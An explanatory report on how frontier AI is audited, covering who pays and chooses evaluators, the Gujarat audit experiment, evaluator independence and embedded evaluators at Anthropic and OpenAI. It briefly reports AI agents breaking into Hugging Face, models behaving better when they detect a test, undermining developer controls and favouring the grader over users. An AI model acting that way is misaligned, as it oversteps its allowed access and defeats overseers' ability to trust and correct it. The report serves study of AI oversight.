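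Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary measures were good but rested only on "their goodwill", which he didn't think was enough. Under such measures, public trust would depend on companies continuing to volunteer information that might damage them. The same objection applies to both government institutes, since a developer can stop cooperating with them when it expects a bad result.

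Parliament could remove that option in Britain. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists the lack of statutory powers to obtain models among the gaps in British law. Even with such powers, a developer could avoid a British test by not releasing its model in Britain, though it would lose British customers. *Guardrails for growth* also lists the lack of a "power to stop". Without one, the institute could have full access to a model, find a serious danger and still be unable to prevent the model's release.

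## How choosing and paying the examiner affects findings

Under the White House Accord, each developer chooses its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit. This arrangement, called auditee pays, is also becoming law in some places. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance. A company that chooses its auditor can pick one that is less likely to find problems.

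### A developer's choice of auditor

A simple model shows when a developer would want a strict auditor. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An AI model has a serious flaw with probability *p*, and an auditor finds the flaw with probability *s*. If the auditor finds it, repairs and a delayed release cost the developer *D*. If the auditor misses it, the flaw later causes an accident that costs the developer *L* in lawsuits and lost customers. The developer's expected cost is

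*p*[*sD* + (1 − *s*)*L*] + the auditor's fee.

Now suppose the developer can hire a strict auditor, who finds the flaw with probability *s*₁, or a lenient one, who finds it with a lower probability *s*₂. The strict auditor is the cheaper choice only if

*p*(*s*₁ − *s*₂)(*L* − *D*) > the extra fee.

The left side is the extra chance of catching a flaw times what the developer saves by learning of it before the accident.

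Suppose three in ten AI models have a serious flaw. A strict auditor finds 80 percent of these flaws and a lenient one finds 20 percent, so the strict auditor catches 18 more per hundred models. Each flaw found costs the developer $5 million in repairs and delay, and the strict auditor charges $0.9 million more per audit. The developer prefers the strict auditor only if a missed flaw would cost it more than $10 million. If a missed flaw would cost $8 million, the strict auditor would save the developer an average of $0.54 million per model before the extra fee, less than the fee itself.

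The inequality leaves out other people's losses, which are the basis of the case for public testing. A developer that would lose $8 million from a missed flaw would hire the lenient auditor however much the flaw cost the public. A late release might cost a developer in a close race $50 million, and it would then hire the strict auditor only if a missed flaw would cost it more than $55 million.

The model assumes that the developer can tell the two auditors apart and cares only about its own costs. It also leaves out false alarms, which are a legitimate reason to avoid some strict auditors. Its most doubtful assumption is that each auditor's strictness is fixed, because an auditor who wants to keep a client can become more lenient.

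Suppose that reporting a flaw gives an auditor a 50 percent chance of losing a $2 million contract, while hiding it carries a 5 percent chance of exposure, which would cost the auditor $10 million in other business. Reporting the flaw then costs $1 million on average, compared with $0.5 million for hiding it, so the auditor has a financial incentive to hide it. If a third party assigned the auditor's clients, reporting the flaw would cost the auditor nothing. If a second team rechecked one report in five and always found hidden flaws, hiding one would cost at least $2 million on average.

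### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tried both changes on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors, who measure emissions in three seasons a year and report to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports.

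Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have such audits. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

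1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these repeats back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

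The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges back-check a sample of those plants too, so they could compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. For particles in smoke, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit, but back-checks showed that 59 percent were above it. The auditors' readings clustered between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, which suggests that they made up numbers that looked safe but unremarkable.

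| Particle readings at 75–100 percent of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new system made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report compliance falsely, though some still did, as the table shows.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the new system did more than attract better auditors. They already knew how to take an accurate reading, so training or certificates would have done little to make their reports more accurate.

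Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is consistent with the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The estimated reduction is partly due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping their readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

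Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, back-checks and pay for accuracy, or show that changing who pays would be enough. They expected some of the changes to fail alone. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency despite back-checks, and if auditors were paid more but not back-checked, they could still take bribes.

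The evidence on pay for accuracy is weaker. Pollution readings under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when this pay began. But every auditor in that system got the new terms at the same time, so something else at that time could have caused the jump.

Two conditions in Gujarat would be hard to reproduce in AI. First, competent teams that measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, while competent red teams may find different flaws in the same model. Second, the regulator acted on what it learned: about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the study. An AI developer whose auditor reports only to the board has less to fear from an honest report, so honest AI audits may change reports more than conduct.

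### Shopping for a rating

Before the financial crisis of 2008, companies that sold bonds and mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Sellers could also "shop" for a rating by asking several agencies and publishing only the highest. Shopping inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose a bond deserves an A, and each agency mistakenly gives it a higher AA one time in five. A seller who asks one agency has a 20 percent chance of an AA. If the agencies' mistakes are unrelated, a seller who asks three and publishes the highest rating has a 49 percent chance.

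Agencies that notice this have a reason to give more generous ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that suggest some did. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and that the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies it rated. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

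In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for their ratings upfront. An agency could then keep its fee after delivering bad news, but sellers could still choose a different agency next time. Similarly, AI evaluators who refuse pay that depends on their findings can deliver bad news without losing their fee, but their clients can still choose a different evaluator next time.

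An AI developer can also shop for results, by commissioning three outside tests and describing the most flattering one in its system card. Readers could detect this only if developers had to list every test they commissioned, including those they abandoned. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) suggests how easily a test could go unreported. It covers a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside developers, and METR let participants leave silently until they had approved the use of their confidential information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but a reader can't tell whether a fifth company left.

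### Who tests AI models, and who funds the testers

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced the evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Developers ran 68 percent of the 519 evaluations internally, and outside evaluators ran the rest, an average of about two per card. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. A small group of foundations, companies and governments provided much of the funding, which was more concentrated than chance would explain.

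The study could count only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it omits unpublished tests and undisclosed donations. Its percentages are also a poor measure of effort, because a week-long attack and an automated quiz can each count as one evaluation. Concentrated funding may mean only that few donors are interested in the field. To learn whether funding affects findings, researchers would have to compare what differently funded evaluators report about the same model.

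Evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR is funded by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. These tokens are a payment in kind, but it would be odd to object to them, since an evaluator has to run a model to test it.

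Apollo Research, by contrast, generally charges its clients a fair market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on the results, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations Apollo evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. Apollo wants evaluation to grow into an established industry, which would be difficult if every test depended on donations.

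METR's policy means it has no fee to lose, but it could still lose access. Brundage and colleagues observe that outside assessors depend on developers' goodwill to see the next model and may feel pressure to soften their criticism. METR was unusually frank about this in its pilot report, acknowledging that its need for good working relationships with companies affected the study's design and some smaller judgements, such as which redactions to contest. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but it made the sort of concessions one would expect from a hired auditor, even though it was not paid.

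An organisation can also depend too much on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single gift of $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving to the research group in October 2026, after $8.5 million from the same foundation in April 2025. A group in that position can risk annoying any AI company, but it would struggle to replace its main donor.

### The dispute over independence

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups that includes METR, published an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Embedded evaluators are outside examiners who get access similar to that of a developer's own staff. The letter, which drew more than 100 signatures, calls for evaluators that frontier developers don't own or govern, that do no other significant business with those developers, and that accept no reward tied to their findings. It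 also calls on each developer to use several evaluators and let them say where they disagree.

Bak-Coleman (2026) replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's own members don't look independent. According to the paper, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all of them. For example, the head of Guidelight, a Forum member, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR.

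Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity with oil money funded the inspectors. The post also uses METR's own test to criticize the Forum. The test in METR's policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would have "materially less trust" in the assessment.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) raises friendships as another conflict of interest. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and also argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

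Neither critic shows that a donor or a friend changed a finding. Bak-Coleman says the point is the structure and whether the public can trust it, so a record of honest reports would answer only part of the criticism. The direction of any bias is also less obvious than in Gujarat, where every plant wanted low readings. An evaluator could depend both on a donor with shares in an AI company, who may prefer reassuring results, and on one who fears an AI catastrophe, who may find alarming results more persuasive.

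People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman by pointing to AEF-1, its earlier rules for independent evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) summarises these rules as covering access to models, pay that depends on results, and when evaluators should step aside. But *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found gaps in them. The employment check misses people who recently left a developer, consulted for one or have a job offer from one. Evaluators must disclose if a competitor owns part of them, but the rules don't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

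The Forum could close most of these gaps by rewriting its rules. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, want evaluators to disclose financial relationships and staff to wait before moving between developers and auditors, in either direction. But long waiting periods would make evaluations harder to staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI, and former employees of developers are among those who know best where to look for problems.

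Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer, because evaluators can set rules for themselves but the developer decides whom to invite back. The Forum's letter also leaves that decision with the developer.

### Levies, pooled funds and assignment

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the auditee pay, including industry levies, funds run by regulators, and payments by insurers or business customers in high-stakes sectors. They do not yet recommend any of these, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The main proposals differ in where the money comes from and who picks the examiner.

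| Scheme | Who picks the examiner | Who provides the money | What could still distort findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee pays | Developer | Developer | Fear of losing the client |
| Donations | Usually the developer, by granting access | Foundations, individuals, governments | Donors' interests, fear of losing access |
| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund | Developers that choose to join | Threats to leave the fund |
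| Compulsory levy | Depends on the law | All developers above some size | Lobbying of whoever spends the money |
| Regulator assignment | Regulator | Developers or taxpayers | Political pressure, careless auditors |

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund to which each leading company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, so even a single small contribution would have matched the American testing centre's annual budget. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial money.

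The main attraction of a fund like this is that it could start without a new law. But a company that disliked an assessor could threaten to withdraw its contribution, and could refuse access even while it paid. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a consortium that would set priorities for evaluations, delegate the evaluations and accredit evaluators. The consortium would have the same weakness to some degree, because developers would be members.

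A compulsory levy removes developers' threat to stop paying, but auditors would still have a reason to please developers who choose them. The worked model suggests that who chooses the auditor matters at least as much as where the fee comes from, though the Gujarat experiment can't confirm this because it changed both.

Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors after a set period. Rotation may not be enough, because an auditor who has to leave one client still needs a reputation that appeals to the next. Gujarat's old system limited auditors to three consecutive years at a plant, and false reports were still common.

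Having a regulator assign the examiner deals with that problem most directly, but developers would have reasonable objections. They would have to show trade secrets to a firm they hadn't chosen, and a firm that understands hacking may know nothing about biological viruses. The regulator could pick at random among firms qualified for each kind of risk. If only two firms qualify, picking at random makes little difference, though it would still stop a developer from rewarding the more lenient one.

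The regulator would also have to decide who writes the tests. Thurnherr and colleagues note that the line between developing an evaluation and conducting it is sometimes blurred. If an assigned examiner ran the developer's own tests, the developer would regain much of its influence. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) recommends that public institutes build and maintain tests, and that the law protect these institutes from the companies whose systems they measure. Private firms could then run tests that their clients did not design.

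Finally, somebody has to check the assigned auditors, because on a flat fee they earn the same for a careless audit as for a careful one. In Gujarat, auditors measured about seven pollutants at each of hundreds of plants, so the back-checks soon revealed which auditors were inaccurate. If five frontier developers each had four audits a year, repeating a fifth of them would mean only four repeats a year. That is far too few to rank auditors, so a regulator would need to repeat most of the audits.

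The regulator could also plant flaws to test auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator wouldn't release extra pollution to test an auditor, but engineers can train a copy of an AI model to have a known dangerous flaw and give the auditor that copy instead of the real model. An auditor who missed most of the planted flaws would lose future assignments. The regulator would need the developer's help to make the copy, and would have to keep the developer from warning the auditor.

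## What evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI may see and publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI. These pledges are easier to judge than most because by mid-November both companies had named their evaluators, and much of what the evaluators had agreed to was public.

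Under Amodei's pledge, which Gyges quotes, the evaluators would verify that Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees. Unlike those supervisors, who have a government's legal powers, the evaluators work there at Anthropic's invitation.

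### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind that summer's best-known incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development.

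Apollo gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. First, developers use new models internally, often long before release, and a model that worked against its developer could do serious damage in that time, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company as much as on the model. An evaluator who can only send questions to a model can't find out whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it, or what the staff do when an alarm goes off. Third, a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual, so an evaluator needs evidence from outside the test, such as records of the model's ordinary work.

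Apollo stood to gain from this argument because it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the argument's first two reasons are hard to dispute, since they concern events and procedures that a test of the released model doesn't cover.

### The Forum's five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September, six days after Altman's promise. It sets five minimum conditions:

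1. Evaluators are free of developers' ownership, other significant business and rewards tied to findings. They also disclose conflicts of interest and have full editorial control.
2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak directly to the developer's board. Redactions are time-limited and protect only intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety.
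4. Developers can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and the evaluators' funding continues even if the findings are unflattering.
5. Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and offices as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to relevant staff candidly and one to one.

The signatories included the chief executive of Transluce and staff of METR and SecureBio, all in a personal capacity. Their organisations then negotiated with the developers, so the letter is a good record of what people on the evaluators' side wanted before they had to compromise.

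### The agreements

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work, and named Accenture and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, as further evaluators. OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November.

| Developer | Evaluator | Task | Reported access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's own risk team |
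| Anthropic | Accenture | Red teaming, alignment assessments, tests of safeguards | Details unsettled in September |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models undermine their developer's controls | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Models' inner workings |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, training and test records, monitoring records |
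| OpenAI | Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts |

SecureBio's terms with Anthropic do not appear to be public, although the Forum's letter names SecureBio as an early adopter of the AEF-1 rules.

The teams are small. METR has six people at Anthropic, where Amodei pledged ongoing access. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December and including Christmas. That is enough time to answer a few well-chosen questions, but not to oversee a whole company.

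### Employee access, promised and delivered

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to the fifth condition. The team has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team's access to internal systems is almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The Forum's letter also uses internal risk assessors as its benchmark.

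OpenAI's agreements give evaluators much less access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo describes its project as a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation, with "scoped rules of access".

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Staff often discuss a problem in messages well before anyone writes a report about it. Von Arx also said that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. At OpenAI, Apollo can speak freely only to employees the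 company has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts the team, even an employee with a concern about the company, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

OpenAI says that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. Anthropic had also said that no standards existed. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said that assessors are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for judging its safety claims. A company has sensible reasons to try a new arrangement on a small scale before showing outsiders most of its secrets, but Altman had not promised a small trial.

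Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and says that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. But he observes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's promise. The Accord is the easier of the two pledges to meet because it doesn't specify what access evaluators get, so OpenAI can plausibly claim to have kept it.

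### Who chooses the questions

The Forum's conditions don't cover who decides what evaluators examine, so a developer could give complete access to everything except the part with the problem. OpenAI published its own priorities on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as four areas for assessment and seven principles for how the work should run. The first area is the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing the risks of an activity adequately. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions of a safety case, and whether training rewards deception.

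These are good questions, and a company that wanted an easy review would be unlikely to suggest the last one. Apollo's four questions are similar: whether training encourages models to undermine controls, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried to do so during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it.

METR has more freedom. According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, the first phase is limited to one reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns by being rewarded for success. But within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches in response to what it finds. It is looking partly for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors missed.

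That freedom matters because an evaluator who only checks a developer's claims may confirm them all and still miss the worst problem, if the developer left it out. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk about "verifying" or "auditing" safety, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to prove or disprove, and no company's claims cover all the important questions. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, would rather have evaluators form their own hypotheses about what could go wrong and look for evidence, as scientists do.

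### Other business between evaluator and developer

Accenture departs most clearly from the Forum's first condition. The consultancy helps companies and governments deploy AI, and in December 2025 it announced a business group with Anthropic and plans to train about 30,000 of its staff on Anthropic's Claude models. That looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the letter rules out. A damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales of services built on it.

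Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a different test. Evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could pass because it has annual revenue of about $70 billion and would survive losing Anthropic's business. But its size protects its finances more than its findings, because the partner who manages the Anthropic account may care a great deal about that one client.

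Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. That is at least $200 million a year each on average, or 20 times the annual budget of the American government's testing centre. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the partnership. The announcement describes the money as an investment rather than a fee, and says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

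Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, also fits poorly as a third-party evaluator. It will publish some of its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, which would make Goodfire a second-party evaluator. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it may find it hard to assess a possible future buyer impartially.

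Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several studies, including one that stress-tested training meant to stop models from scheming. It will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine controls, so it may have to judge methods it helped to test. Their past work together has included findings unfavourable to OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work showing that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour satisfying the grader over doing what users ask.

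Neither METR nor Transluce takes a fee, though OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing and provides devices and temporary workspace. OpenAI's protocols for all four evaluators address conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Both developers have partly met the second condition by inviting several organisations. Anthropic is also in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. But OpenAI has given each evaluator a different subject, so they will have few occasions to disagree. The letter called for differing viewpoints, which would emerge more readily if two evaluators looked at the same training run.

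### Retaliation and the three dismissals

A developer can punish even an unpaid evaluator by not inviting it back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore be finishing its first report without knowing how much access it will have for the second. OpenAI also has to approve Transluce's embedded staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

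Transluce has some protection. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can go to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, which would make it harder for OpenAI's managers to suppress a bad result.

Employees who help evaluators may have less protection. On 1 October, two days after its president signed the Accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company alleged that they had mishandled confidential information (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*), and said in a statement that they had done so "outside established company procedures".

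The researchers dispute this and say they believe all their dealings with outsiders were part of their jobs. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, gives more of their side. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident, because of an OpenAI computing error, and reported it within minutes. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

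Koch helps AI whistleblowers and wrote the article to argue against self-policing, so it is an advocate's account. METR was among those that investigated the break-in, but neither side's public statements establish that contact with METR was the reason for any of the dismissals. OpenAI may have been enforcing ordinary confidentiality rules or punishing people for the kind of openness Altman had just promised. Either way, other employees have learned that they can lose their job if they misjudge the line between helping an evaluator and leaking. The Forum's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation, but not the employees who talk to them.

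### What evaluators may publish

All three evaluators whose publication terms are known in some detail accept redactions, and all three can tell readers if the redactions matter. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

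This last rule has a legitimate purpose, because a single employee may be wrong about the company. But it also gives OpenAI a say over testimony that may be embarrassing because it is true. Apollo may report a refusal, which limits the harm, and a long list of refusals would itself be informative.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". That phrase covers much more than the Forum's list, because nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one and the board committee will learn what it finds. The damage such models could do was one of Apollo's main reasons for embedding evaluators.

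Under a new arrangement, Anthropic can require some redactions to METR's risk analysis but can't veto its publication. Anthropic still had a veto over a review that METR published five days after the arrangement was announced.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the chance of its models causing a catastrophe is low. METR had criticised one before the pledge. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's argument that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how Anthropic used the models. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests, and it would probably have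 disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developer didn't intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, because METR had agreed to the review before getting embedded access. They call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part, but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic and kept all its conclusions.

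Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if a model were misaligned. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but they relied mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on the safeguards or on training that made the models trustworthy.

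They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This criticism is serious because Anthropic's argument relies partly on limits to its models' abilities, which the company is working to overcome. As the models improve, the argument will have to rely more on its other parts.

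METR published two more documents on 5 November, after seeing much more. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

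METR had seen only a report when it wrote its October review, but readers could see its whole argument. By November it had seen far more, less of which readers could check. Cotra had warned in September that if evaluators publish only their judgements, nobody can tell a thorough evaluator from a friendly one. She also wanted companies to learn from the published evidence about their competitors, whereas Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that competitors would learn from the redacted material. Its concern is reasonable for methods of speeding up AI research, since evidence that a method works encourages competitors to adopt it. It would be a weaker excuse for hiding how well the company's monitoring works.

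### Whether bad news cost METR its access

Between May and November, METR published three sets of findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, and Anthropic gave it more access during that time. OpenAI also invited METR in, although METR had published a report in August on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. An evaluator that reports unwelcome findings can therefore keep working with the two developers, at least for a while. This is evidence against the view that developers want only reassurance.

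It is weaker evidence about a market. METR takes no fee, so neither company was paying for criticism, and most firms that sell tests couldn't afford to work for free. The arrangements behind the May and October reviews also predated the September pledges. The pledge can explain the deeper access and the end of the veto, but not Anthropic's willingness to let METR criticise it.

The bad news was also fairly mild. METR agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low, so none of its reviews gave Anthropic a reason to withdraw a model. The November findings may have hurt Anthropic more, since NPR reports that they raised concern about AI building more powerful AI without human help, and some people in the field are calling for new regulation against that. A harder test will come if METR concludes that a model is too dangerous to use. Anthropic would then have to decide whether to stop using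 it and whether to invite METR back.

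## Whether the tests and certificates on sale measure danger

METR's team at Anthropic can look at the company's internal records, but few buyers get that kind of access. A hospital that rents a model has to rely on what it can buy or ask a supplier for, such as a certificate, a red-teaming report or a guardrail score. These measure a company's procedures or a model's behaviour in a test. The hospital cares about the harm the model does in use, and has to infer it from these measurements.

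### What the certificates claim

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's procedures for managing its AI. Certification firms issue the certificates, rather than the international standards body ISO itself. A companion standard from ISO (2025) requires them to state on each certificate that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services". A certified supplier therefore can't say that its chatbot is certified.

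The companion standard is fairly strict about who may certify. Auditors need at least four years' work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI. A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, security or risk, or carry out their internal audits under another name. It must refuse to proceed if a client withholds confidential records the audit needs. These rules make the certificate better evidence about a company's procedures, but the company could switch to a more dangerous model, follow its own procedures for doing so, and remain certified.

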